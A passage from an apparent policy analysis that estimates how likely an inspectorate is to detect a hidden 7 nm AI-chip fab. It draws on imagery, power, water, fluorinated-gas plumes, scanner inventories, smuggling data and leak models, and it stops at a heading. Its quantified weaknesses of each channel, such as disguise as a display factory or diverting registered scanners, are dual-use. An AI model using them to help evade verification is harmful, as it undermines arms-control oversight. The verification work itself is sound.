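No published count of buildings that resemble fabs appears to exist, so the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose a large industrial country starts 5,000 factory buildings of this size in three years. One in ten has its own substation and a bank of cooling towers, and one in ten of those also has gas tanks and chemical treatment. That leaves 50 candidates, excluding declared fabs. Most would make displays, solar cells or batteries, or package chips. If the hidden fab is among the 50 and analysts can study only 5 to 20 of them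 closely, with no good way to choose, they have a 10–40% chance of picking it. Spread over three years of construction, this is a rate of 0.035 to 0.17 a year.

The detection rate should fall once production starts, because a finished building changes little. With a guessed rate of 0.01 to 0.05 a year for the two years of operation, the five-year detection probability from imagery alone is 12% to 46%.

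The six nuclear cases give reason to favour the lower half of that range. Satellites are not known to have supplied the first tip in any of them. If satellites normally supplied it in more than 39% of discoveries, the chance of seeing none in six would be below 5%. Commercial imagery has improved a great deal since most of those discoveries, though Fordow went unnoticed in pictures that already existed.

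The other reason comes from data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15%. This is not a failure rate, because Epoch concentrated on the largest and most visible sites, and few of the owners were hiding anything. But the gap shows that knowing who owns the chips is not enough to know where they are.

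*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends using images as an independent check on permits and company publications. A hidden fab would not have accurate permits, so analysts would have to use images to find candidate sites as well as to check them.

Putting the fab underground would hide the building but create other traces. Excavating an underground hall of the same area and 20 metres high would produce 800,000 cubic metres of rock and soil, or about 80,000 truckloads of 10 cubic metres. Scher and Thiergart list geophysical methods that governments already use to detect underground construction. The fab would also still have to release its heat somewhere. However, analysts who notice a large excavation may still badly misjudge its purpose, as happened with the tunnels at Kumchang-ri.

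### Huawei and SMIC as a test

Analysts have publicly identified several Chinese fabs using satellite images. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) has the fullest set, which adds to the Shenzhen plants that the Financial Times linked to Huawei. It was published by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that argues for tighter export controls.

The images there mostly show which facilities are next to each other. PXW makes advanced processors and is on the Entity List, the US register of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up that is not on the list, was building a cleanroom across the street from it. A new Pensun fab stands next to an SMIC plant, and only one of the two is listed. At another SMIC site, an enclosed bridge joins two fabs so that an overhead track can carry wafers between them. One of these fabs works on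 AI chips and is on the list, while the other runs older processes and can import more freely.

The pictures do not show what crosses the bridge. They also can't show that Huawei is behind Pengjin, which presents itself as a maker of gallium nitride chips, a type used in power supplies and radio equipment. From above, a cleanroom for these chips looks much like one for processors. Patel and colleagues linked the companies using a corporate ownership chart and earlier press reports.

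None of these sites was seriously hidden. The firms had registered names and built in the open, in some cases beside well-known fabs. They were trying to get around import rules, which requires a plausible legal identity, whereas a state hiding a fab from a treaty inspectorate would try to avoid any association with chips. The published cases also include only successes. Nobody has counted the fabs that the same analysts missed or the ordinary factories they wrongly suspected, so the cases don't give a detection probability. They show that analysts can locate a fab when it has a name and its neighbours make chips, and that the probability for a disguised fab must be lower.

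### The 7 nm surprise of 2023

Even when a fab's address and owner are public, what it makes can stay hidden. On 29 August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor SMIC had made at 7 nm. The United States had been using export controls since 2020 to try to keep SMIC from making chips at 10 nm or below. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the think tank CSIS, calls the chip a legitimate breakthrough and describes the questions it raised about whether the controls worked.

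SMIC's buildings were publicly known. It had been selling 7 nm chips since July 2022 at the latest, and possibly since July 2021. The phone that made this widely known came 13 to 25 months after the first sales. The earlier chips were for mining cryptocurrency, and they were easier to make because they lack the dense memory that a phone processor needs. Part of the surprise was therefore how good the process had become.

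Satellite images could not have shown whether SMIC's plant was making 7 nm chips, because most of the machines inside are the same as those used for older chips. Industry sources told CSIS that fabs can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment between the 14 nm class and the 10 nm class and below. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, SemiAnalysis, 2023) says that suppliers sold SMIC tools for 28 nm lines and that SMIC used them for 7 nm. Analysts still disagreed about the plant's yield and capacity after they had opened a phone containing the chip and photographed the chip's transistors. Some put the yield at 10%, a figure that *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* calls nonsense. Estimates of how many 7 nm wafers the first fab could start each month ranged from 30,000 to 50,000.

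A product on sale in shops revealed the process. If a state used a hidden fab's chips only in its own data centres, outsiders would have none to buy and take apart. Observers who found the building might also mistake it for an unimportant fab making older types of chip, which would be the same as missing it under an agreement limited to advanced chips.

### Electricity

The power a fab draws depends on how many wafers it processes and how much electricity each one needs:

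MW = wafer starts per month × kWh per wafer ÷ 730,000

The 730,000 is the 730 hours in a month multiplied by the 1,000 kilowatts in a megawatt. At an assumed 1,000 kWh per wafer, producing 20,000 wafers a month requires about 27 MW. Published figures for actual use are higher.

| Source of the figure | kWh per 7 nm wafer | Power at 20,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 1,000 | 27 MW |
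| Zhang and colleagues, older lithography | 1,070 | 29 MW |
| Zhang and colleagues, with EUV | 1,520 | 42 MW |
| TSMC average for all its processes, 2024 | 1,600 | 44 MW |
| TSMC average per layer, 2025, for 60 layers | 2,080 | 57 MW |

*Embodied Carbon Accounting through Spatial-Temporal Embodied Carbon Models* (Zhang et al., 2023) lists electricity use of 1.52 kWh per square centimetre of silicon for 7 nm and 2.15 kWh for 7 nm with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns in one exposure. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres.

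The TSMC rows start from measurements. According to its *2025 Sustainability Report*, TSMC used 25,550 GWh (25.55 billion kWh) of electricity in 2024, and the Alliance for Water Stewardship gives its capacity that year as more than 16 million wafers. That is about 1,600 kWh per wafer of capacity, averaged over old and new processes and including idle capacity. For 2025, TSMC also reports 34.7 kWh per layer of circuitry printed on a wafer. Patel, Ahmad and Xie put SMIC's 7 nm process at just over 60 layers, which gives about 2,080 kWh per wafer.

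That last figure is probably too high. imec (2024) puts the greenhouse-gas emissions of a 3 nm wafer at 1,941 kg and attributes 53% of them to electricity. At the carbon intensity it assumes, that is about 2,000 kWh, and a 7 nm wafer should need less. TSMC's per-layer average also includes new plants that were running far below capacity.

The sources also conflict over which kind of 7 nm fab uses more electricity. A state under export controls would have to do without EUV and expose many layers several times. That route takes less electricity in Zhang's table, but imec (2025) reports that changing to EUV lowers the energy per wafer significantly. Throughput may explain the difference, since a 2020 imec calculation found that, for the densest wiring, an EUV machine matched the older method's energy use only if it processed 110 wafers an hour. A factor of two is thus a fair width for the range.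 *CarbonClarity* (2025), a model of the uncertainty in chips' carbon footprints, gives a similar spread for 7 nm, with an average of 2.52 kg of carbon dioxide per square centimetre and a standard deviation of 0.99.

A load of 29 to 57 MW is large for a factory but small for a national grid. An electric steelworks that melts a million tonnes of scrap a year, at about 400 kWh a tonne, averages 46 MW. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala describe substations in China that serve aluminium mills and carry several gigawatts, so a 40 MW fab would use about 2% of a 2 GW one. China uses roughly 10,000 billion kWh a year, and such a fab would use 0.0035% of that. In a country that uses 50 billion kWh, the share would be 0.7%, still too small to stand out from a normal year's growth in demand. Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected the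 growth was exaggerated, but that method works only for a whole economy and can't detect one fab.

The smallest electrical load an observer can detect depends on the records available. A utility's customer accounts would easily show a 40 MW load, but not electricity that a plant generated for itself. An outside observer can look for power lines and substations in satellite images. Scher and colleagues say the public can already see these for aluminium smelters and desalination plants. They add that governments may share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

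A fab's steady electricity load offers some help in detecting it. According to Gallagher, 40–50% of a fab's electricity goes to air handling, pumps and chillers, which run whether or not wafers are moving. If 45% of the load stays constant and the rest follows output, a fab at half production still draws about 73% of its full load. But data centres and smelters also run steadily, and many customers use as much power as a fab. If two-thirds of China's electricity goes to industry, and a tenth of that goes to plants of about 43 MW, the country has around 1,700 such plants. Electricity use is also a poor guide to the process node. On Zhang's figures, 20,000 wafers a month at 28 nm use the same electricity as about 12,000 at 7 nm.

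Electricity data add almost nothing to the images for a watcher without customer records. A watcher with records might find a false label by comparing each customer's declared business with its load. The estimated detection rate during operation, which is a judgement, is 0.01 to 0.10 a year across both cases. This gives a 2–18% chance of detection over two years.

### Water and heat

Fabs rinse wafers repeatedly in very pure water. TSMC used 153.3 litres of mains water per wafer layer in 2025, or 122.3 litres excluding its newest plants. At 60 layers, the example fab would need 7,300 to 9,200 litres per wafer, or 4,800 to 6,000 cubic metres a day. The higher figure would supply a town of 40,000 people using 150 litres each a day. Including the reclaimed municipal water TSMC also uses would raise these estimates by almost a fifth.

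A fab's water use is easier to notice where it takes a larger share of the regional supply. TSMC takes 98,000 cubic metres a day at its Hsinchu site, 14.8% of the region's supply, which is too much to overlook. In Kaohsiung it takes 19,000, or 1.1%. A secret fab would take 0.9% of Hsinchu's supply and under 0.4% of Kaohsiung's. Water networks commonly lose a tenth or more of their supply to leaks, so a regional water balance would not reveal the fab, though a meter on its own pipe would. A paper mill that makes 300,000 tonnes a year at 10 cubic metres a tonne uses more water than the fab would.

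The contents of a fab's waste water are more informative than the amount of water it takes in. TSMC discharged 117.8 litres per layer in 2025, equivalent to about 4,600 cubic metres a day from the example fab. The company tracks ten pollutants in its discharge, including fluoride, ammonia, copper, cobalt and arsenic. A sample from the fab's drain containing several of these would point to electronics manufacturing, but display and solar-cell factories release a similar mixture, and treatment plants remove much of it. No measurement shows how far downstream the mixture would remain recognisable.

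Water use provides a check on the power estimate. TSMC takes in 35.5 litres more water per layer than it discharges, and most of the difference presumably evaporates in cooling towers. For the example fab, the difference is about 1,400 tonnes a day. Evaporating that much water removes about 40 MW of heat. Nearly all the electricity a fab uses becomes heat, so this figure can be compared with the 29 to 57 MW calculated from electricity use, and it falls near the middle of that range.

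Infrared satellites could detect that heat, but it would not stand out much. The thermal cameras on the US Landsat satellites resolve areas about 100 metres across, and each satellite returns every 16 days. Cooling towers covering 1,500 square metres, with surfaces 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, would raise the average temperature of one such area by about 1.5 °C. Ordinary roofs differ from one another by more than that on a sunny day. Night images would be better, and a plant that is equally warm on every visit, including weekends, probably runs around the clock. Scher and Thiergart propose the same test for data centres. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared promising for data centres but list hidden cooling as a possible way to evade it.

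A hidden fab would draw much of its full water and power for months before it had made a useful number of chips, which would help an observer detect it early. Seven new TSMC units, most of them still qualifying their production lines, used about 20% of the company's mains water in 2025, an average of nearly 10,000 cubic metres a day each, while contributing very little output. TSMC's 3 nm process needed 50% more electricity per unit of product in its first year of volume production than in its second.

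Few watchers would have the records needed to detect a fab from its water use or heat. A detection rate of 0.01 to 0.05 a year for the two channels together gives a 2–10% chance of detection over the two years of operation. This rate is a judgement, like the rates for imagery and electricity.

### Fluorinated gases

Fabs use fluorine-based gases, mainly nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃), sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆) and carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄), to etch patterns and clean deposition chambers. TSMC reports that its treatment units destroy 96% of its fluorinated gases. In 2020 imec assumed 95% for NF₃ and noted that the newest systems reach 99%, which would let a fifth as much gas escape.

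Two estimates of the fluorinated gas emissions that remain after treatment agree fairly well. TSMC reported manufacturing emissions equivalent to 13.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, and fluorinated gases made up 10.3% of that. Spread over about 830 million wafer layers, their share comes to around 100 kg for a 60-layer wafer. Zhang and colleagues list 200 grams per square centimetre at 7 nm, or about 140 kg per wafer. The example fab would therefore release gas equivalent to 24,000 to 34,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Without treatment, it could release several times more. Direct emissions from a 3 nm wafer are about 640 kg without treatment and 130 kg with it, according to imec's 2024 figures.

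CF₄ and NF₃ warm the atmosphere thousands of times more strongly than the same mass of carbon dioxide, so the mass a fab emits is small. Assuming an even split of 30,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent between the two gases, the fab would release about 2 tonnes of CF₄ and 0.9 tonnes of NF₃ in a year.

With these quantities, the plume calculation used earlier for krypton shows the fab adding about 0.2 parts per trillion of CF₄ at 100 kilometres. That is an increase of 0.2% over a background of roughly 90 parts per trillion, which is about the smallest change the best laboratory instruments can measure. NF₃ is a better indicator because its background is only 3 or 4 parts per trillion. The fab would add about 0.1, an increase of around 3%, which a good instrument could probably measure.

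The international network that tracks such gases has only a dozen or so stations, and the area within 100 kilometres of twelve stations is a quarter of one percent of the world's land. The network is meant to follow the global average, so its stations can be well away from industry. The chance that it would reveal one hidden fab is practically zero.

A purpose-built network would do better. At the station density worked out for krypton, at least one station would be downwind of the fab on about 3% of days. Because a fab emits throughout its working life, two years of operation would give about 22 days of useful samples. That might be enough to suggest a source and a rough direction in a remote region, but not near other electronics factories or a large aluminium smelter. TSMC's emissions are about 46 times those of the example fab, and a large smelter can release more CF₄ than the fab. This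 judgement rests on arithmetic, because no published test appears to have traced fluorinated gases to an individual fab from a distance.

Satellites are even less suitable. An increase of 0.1 or 0.2 parts per trillion in the lowest kilometre of air barely changes the whole column that a satellite measures, and no satellite in service is known to measure these gases well enough to pick out one factory. Fabs also emit nitrous oxide, about 19 tonnes a year for the example fab based on TSMC's figures, but farm soils emit so much of it that the fab's share would not help detect it.

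Emissions are much easier to detect close to the site. One kilometre downwind, in a plume assumed as before to be 200 metres wide and 50 metres deep, the air would contain about fifty times the normal level of NF₃ and five times the normal level of CF₄. If the fab destroyed 99% of its gases instead of 95%, the NF₃ level would still be about ten times normal. A flask of air collected from a nearby public road could therefore rule out that the site is a warehouse or a steelworks, though not that it is a display factory. This method can check a suspected site but cannot help find one, because the sampler must already know where to go.

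### The physical channels together

| Channel | Trace of the large 7 nm fab | Detection rate per year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery | Building of 4 hectares | 0.035–0.17 in construction, 0.01–0.05 in operation | 12–46% |
| Electricity | 29–57 MW | 0.01–0.10 in operation | 2–18% |
| Water and heat | 4,800–6,000 m³ a day, about 40 MW of heat | 0.01–0.05 in operation | 2–10% |
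| Gases, existing stations | Equivalent to 24,000–34,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year | About 0 | About 0 |

The estimates of the fab's traces come from company measurements and engineering models, except for the size of the building, which is assumed. The detection rates are all judgements, so their ranges are wide. If a specialist chose different rates, it would be hard to show that those rates were wrong.

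If the channels were independent, they would together find between 15% and 60% of such fabs within five years. They are unlikely to be independent, because the substation in the image and the load on the grid both reflect the fab's power use, the cooling towers and the evaporated water both reflect its cooling, and a false identity as a display factory would explain all four signs. If the other channels caught only fabs that imagery would have caught anyway, the range would stay at the 12–46% for imagery alone. About 30%, within a range of 15–50%, is a reasonable working value for the large fab. More than half of that chance falls in the construction years, before production starts.

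An inspectorate would be more likely to find a hidden fab if it could use these channels in sequence. Suppose a list of 50 look-alikes drawn up from images has an 80% chance of including the fab. Inspectors collect air near all 50 sites, which clears the battery plants and other sites that don't use these gases and leaves 20. At three visits a year, they enter 15 of the 20 within five years. They would then find the fab about 60% of the time, double the working value, without better satellites or new sensors. The improvement comes from the assumed treaty rights to sample air near factories that probably aren't hidden fabs, and then to enter those that sampling doesn't clear.

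## Equipment purchases and human sources as detection channels

A state that hides a fab has to obtain hundreds of specialised machines and employ people who can run them. Both activities leave evidence far from the site, some of it before the building is finished. In at least three of the six nuclear cases (Iraq, Libya and North Korea), the first tip came from purchases or from people in the supply network.

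### What a fab has to buy

Five companies supply an estimated 80–85% of the world's chip-making equipment, according to the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter export controls on China. The table's entries for machines also come from the committee, but the entries for photoresist and gases are based on general knowledge of the industry.

| Purchase | Main sellers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
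| Lithography scanners | ASML (Netherlands), with about 83% of the market; Nikon and Canon (Japan), mostly for older processes | Before production |
| Etching, deposition and cleaning machines | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Before production |
| Inspection and measurement machines | KLA (US) | Before production |
| Spare parts and servicing | Mostly the companies that made the machines | Throughout |
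| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating | Mostly Japanese chemical companies | Throughout |
| Process gases, such as nitrogen trifluoride | Gas and chemical companies in several countries, including China | Throughout |

Photoresist and gases are hard to use as evidence because the quantities are small and many legal factories buy them. Assuming 2 millilitres per wafer for each of 60 layers, the large 7 nm example fab would use about 29,000 litres of photoresist a year, which would fit in one or two tanker lorries. Based on the emissions estimated earlier, it would also need more than 20 tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride, but world production is tens of thousands of tonnes.

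Machines cost far more, but purchases for one fab can still be a small share of a large market. Assuming a 7 nm fab needs $200 million of equipment for every thousand wafer starts a month, the large example fab would need $4 billion. Spread over two years, that is $2 billion a year, or about 5% of the $38 billion that Chinese buyers spent with the five companies in 2024. An analyst looking only at total spending would not notice the purchases.

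Servicing a scanner may reveal more than the original sale. An engineer who repairs a scanner knows where it is, so a toolmaker's service records show where its machines are. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous commentator on chip-making, describes the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would ban sales of immersion scanners to China. The Senate version would also stop ASML from servicing the ones already there. That would make a hidden fab harder to run, but it would also end the service visits that show where the machines are.

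### How many scanners a fab needs

Scanners are the best machines to count, because every layer of a chip needs one and a single company dominates the market. The number a fab needs is

scanners = (wafer starts per month × exposures per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × hours per month × uptime)

Uptime is the share of the month in which the machine is working. With the 60 layers per wafer used earlier and one exposure per layer, the large example fab makes 1.2 million exposures a month. ASML advertises about 275 wafers an hour for the NXT:1980i, a scanner that Chinese fabs have bought in large numbers. Real fabs run more slowly because some layers need longer exposures and machines stop for tests and repairs. SMIC does not publish its speeds or uptime, so the lower speeds and all the uptimes in the table are assumptions.

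| Case | Wafers per hour | Uptime | Scanners for 20,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised speed | 275 | 90% | 7 |
| Middle case | 150 | 80% | 14 |
| Slow case | 100 | 70% | 24 |

Only some of these have to be immersion scanners, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. If half the exposures need one, the fab needs about 7 immersion scanners in the middle case, and between 4 and 12 across the table. Older machines, which have a larger second-hand market, could handle the other exposures. A fab a tenth of the size would need only one or two scanners in total.

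The seven scanners the example fab would need are a small share of what China has bought. ASML sold 81, 125 and 129 immersion scanners in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its annual reports. The House committee found that China bought 26%, 45% and 70% of them, or about 168 machines in three years. @lithos_graphein cites an estimate of 350 advanced scanners in operation, apparently in China, which is plausible given the sales figures. Seven is about 2% of that total.

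### Tools sold minus tools located

An inspectorate can look for diverted scanners by subtraction, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. It adds up the scanners that toolmakers have sold into a country, then takes away those that owners have scrapped or exported and those that inspectors have located. Any that remain are unaccounted for.

Errors in the records limit how small a diversion inspectors can detect. Suppose honest mistakes typically move the estimated number of missing scanners up or down by about σ, its standard error. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors should raise an alarm only when the estimate exceeds 1.64σ. A diversion must then be at least about 2.9σ scanners (1.64σ + 1.28σ) to have a 90% chance of triggering the alarm.

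| Error in a count of 350 scanners | Smallest diversion with a 90% chance of an alarm | Chance of an alarm if 7 are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (17.5 scanners) | 51 | 11% |
| 2% (7 scanners) | 21 | 26% |
| 1% (3.5 scanners) | 10 | 64% |
| 0.5% (1.75 scanners) | 5 | 99% |

With a 5% error, a state could divert enough immersion scanners for several large fabs without raising an alarm, but with a 0.5% error it could not equip even one. Customs totals and sales estimates probably can't reach that accuracy, but a register of serial numbers might, because inspectors would then be looking for particular machines. They could also check a random sample. If seven of the 350 registered machines in the earlier example were missing, checking 99 would give a 90% chance of discovering that at least one was gone.

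A 2026 dispute shows that even the rarest chipmaking machines can be hard to account for. In June the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV scanners had reached China, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners. It has sold a few hundred, and export rules bar them from China. *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company denied ever shipping one there and called the rumours inaccurate. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) treated the claim as a ridiculed rumour. A customer could still have passed a machine on, but ASML should be able to say where each one is. If the Commerce Department was wrong, it raised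 a false alarm about the machines that should be easiest to track.

A gap in the accounts also doesn't show what happened to the missing items. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia AI chips, but Nvidia later catalogued about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 (37%) unaccounted for. Some may have gone to China, and others may have been in storage or in transit.

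Under a chip agreement, diversion could be harder to detect than smuggling because a state could legally import scanners for a declared fab and then move some to a hidden one, and customs records would not show the move. The House committee documents a related problem with US sales controls, which apply mostly to listed companies. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on the lists fell by about $900 million, while its sales to other Chinese companies that the United States listed later rose by about $2 billion. The committee recommends fitting machines with location tracking, which would address both problems if the trackers were reliable.

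### When a country makes its own machines

Inventory accounting depends on knowing how many machines exist. If a state can build its own scanners, it also controls the sales record. Inspectors then have to find or monitor the scanner factory, and an undeclared one is as much of a problem as an undeclared fab.

China had not reached that point when the House committee reported. Its toolmakers supplied 14% of the domestic market in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, mainly with equipment other than lithography. None had produced a commercially viable immersion or EUV scanner. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap had aimed for domestic immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030.

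Evidence from 2026 suggests that China is making progress in lithography but still depends on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that Huawei is funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to use their machines. The leading Chinese machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. An inspectorate could therefore count lenses as well as machines. But a count based on Zeiss's customer list would have missed these lenses, because they reached the Chinese machine despite Zeiss's restriction on sales.

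EUV is further behind, despite China's claims of a breakthrough (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). A Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt prototype EUV light source made with 90% domestic components (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). An early production machine from ASML used about 250 watts to expose roughly 125 wafers an hour. If speed rises in proportion to power, 15 watts would allow 7 or 8 wafers an hour, and the large example fab would need about five scanners for every layer it printed with EUV. Weak domestic scanners therefore reduce the evidence from purchases but require a larger fab, which would use more power and be easier to see.

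For now, a hidden 7 nm fab would probably depend on foreign immersion scanners, though domestic suppliers could provide some of its other equipment. If Chinese immersion scanners become reliable during a treaty, tracking equipment purchases would become much less useful for detection. Inspectors could limit this loss by first registering the existing machines, which would leave the new domestic industry as the main source of unregistered ones.

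### Chip smuggling as a test

Nobody has counted diverted scanners, but several groups have tried to estimate a similar flow, the advanced AI chips smuggled into China since the United States restricted their sale in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025 and found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median estimate, about 45% of the smuggled computing power left a public trace, and across the interval the share ranges from under a fifth to all of it.

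Epoch estimated the total in two ways. For the diversion estimate, it started with the alleged cases, reduced them to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never arrived, and then scaled the result up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added chips that buyers had imported without a vendor, which gave about 700,000. Epoch ran both calculations many times with randomly drawn inputs and averaged the results.

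The 45% is therefore not a measured detection rate. Epoch had to assume a detection rate to estimate total diversion, so dividing the evidence of diversion by that total partly reproduces the assumption. Epoch's main text gives the assumed rate a median of 25% and a range of 10–80%, while a note gives an upper limit of 60%. The 25% draws on research about tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which Epoch cites detection rates of 25% and 33%.

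The resale estimate provides a better check because it does not use the detection rate. Epoch's list of diversion cases adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 40% of the 700,000. If 80% of the allegations are accurate, which is Epoch's median assumption, the share falls to 32%. Discounting shipments that may not have reached China would lower it further. But the resale estimate ranges from 230,000 to 2.3 million because nobody knows how many vendors there were or how much a typical one sold.

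Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, account for about 89% of the computing power on the list. A few discoveries can therefore expose much of a flow when most of it passes through large operations. Epoch points out that catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier deals, as happened when investigators broke up the Khan network. A fab's purchases would probably be large and repeated too. However, neither the Megaspeed nor the Supermicro case had been proven in court.

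Searches of trade records alone found much less. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and that 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million had reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain about 440 chips, or about 0.1% of the 466,000 that Epoch estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025.

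C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records. The gap between 0.1% and 45% suggests that most of the public evidence came from investigators and reporters who could question people and obtain company documents. An inspectorate with only customs data would probably find less.

Scanners should be easier to track than chips because there are few of them, and one company sells most of them and usually keeps servicing them. But chip smugglers have to find customers, and some advertise openly because reselling restricted chips is legal in China. A state that moved scanners between its own fabs would not need to find customers or advertise.

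As a rough judgement, purchases would have a 20–50% chance of arousing suspicion about the large 7 nm fab within five years, a rate of 0.04 to 0.14 a year. The range starts near the bottom of the smuggling evidence and ends slightly above the 45%, to allow for the smaller number of machines. If half of these suspicions led to the fab's location, which is the standard used for the physical channels, the chance of locating it this way would be 10–25%. Both ranges should be much lower for a state that made its own scanners.

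### How secrets leak

People who know about a fab can also expose it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of this to show that large scientific conspiracies would not stay secret. It assumes that each of N people who know a secret has the same small chance p of exposing it in a year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. The probability of exposure within t years is

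P(t) = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year, which the model uses as the yearly detection rate. For 2,000 people, a p of 4 × 10⁻⁶ (4 in a million) gives a rate of 0.008 and about a 4% chance of detection over five years. A p of 10⁻⁴ gives a rate of 0.18 and about a 60% chance over the same period.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), flawed forensic tests at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated.

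| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

The highest value is 60 times the lowest, and much of the gap may come from how Grimes counted people. He chose large numbers to favour the conspirators, and for PRISM he counted the entire NSA staff. If only 1,000 of them knew about the programme, p would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, close to the FBI value. Grimes also acknowledges that the table contains only exposed secrets, which biases p upward. The same bias affects the nuclear cases. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reuses the lowest estimate, so it adds no evidence about p.

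The original paper also made a mathematical error. It multiplied the elapsed time by the leak rate at the end of the period, even when the number of people had changed. The calculated chance that the secret had already come out could therefore fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the leak rate over time. The formula for a constant number of people did not change, so the 4% and 60% figures stand.

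The correction matters because the number of people who know about a fab grows. Suppose 500 people know during three years of construction and 2,000 during two years of operation.

| p a year | 2,000 people for five years | 500 for three years, then 2,000 for two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% | 2% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9% | 5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 60% | 40% |
| 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 86% | 67% |

The uncorrected formula would also have given the values in the middle column for the growing workforce, because it would have used the final headcount of 2,000 for all five years.

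The model also wrongly treats a yearly probability as a rate, so the rate can never exceed 1, however many people know. Grimes calculates that a faked moon landing known to 411,000 people would have a 95% chance of exposure after 3.7 years. Using N times p as the rate would give 1.8 years. The difference is small for a fab with 2,000 staff. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called the input values unsupportable, and the economist Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published models with changing rates decades earlier. The criticism of the inputs matters more here, because the answer ranges from 2% to 67% depending on p.

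N is also uncertain. A technician may know that a plant makes chips without knowing that the state should have declared it. If only 50 people knew about the obligation, a p of 10⁻⁴ would give a 2.5% chance of exposure in five years. But staff who don't know there is a secret have no reason to protect it, and may mention their work in a job application or to a friend. The model leaves out these leaks.

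### Leaks and recruited sources

Grimes's model describes public leaks, in which someone inside decides to speak or makes a mistake. Intelligence agencies also recruit and question sources in secret. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bombs, kept its purpose from most of the public until August 1945. During that time Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. The project would count as a kept secret in a model of public leaks, although a foreign government knew about it.

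An agency's chance of recruiting a source at a fab depends more on its own effort than on the number of employees. If it approached ten suitable people a year, and each had a 2% chance of agreeing to help, it would have a 64% chance of recruiting at least one within five years, whether the fab employed 500 people or 5,000. But officers usually need a reason to approach the staff of a particular plant, so recruitment is more useful for following up a suspicion than for finding a fab that nobody suspects. An existing source may still happen to learn of an unsuspected fab.

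A recruited source can answer further questions, such as which process the fab uses or how many wafers it starts, and anyone who works there knows where it is. The agency that recruited the source may keep this information secret to protect them. A public leak reaches everyone looking for the fab at once, but the leaker may disappear or refuse to say more.

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, former CIA officer Thomas Mulligan doubts that officers without training would recognise the importance of a conversation about extreme ultraviolet lithography. He writes that officers also tend to report what headquarters has asked for, so they might ignore a lead on a fab if headquarters had not asked about fabs. Cameras, facial recognition and automated analysis of people's movements make it harder to meet sources in secret. He adds that the risk of false information is growing, because a source who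 wants money can use a language model to invent plausible reports.

Mulligan also sees an opportunity in the doubts that many people in AI have about their own work. Some may help a foreign government because they fear what AI could do, even if they don't respond to appeals to national rivalry. Engineers at a secret AI chip fab might have similar doubts, though nobody has measured how many would act on them. An agreement could encourage them to come forward by protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. The House committee recommends similar incentives for reporting breaches of export controls.

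### The Shenzhen prototype

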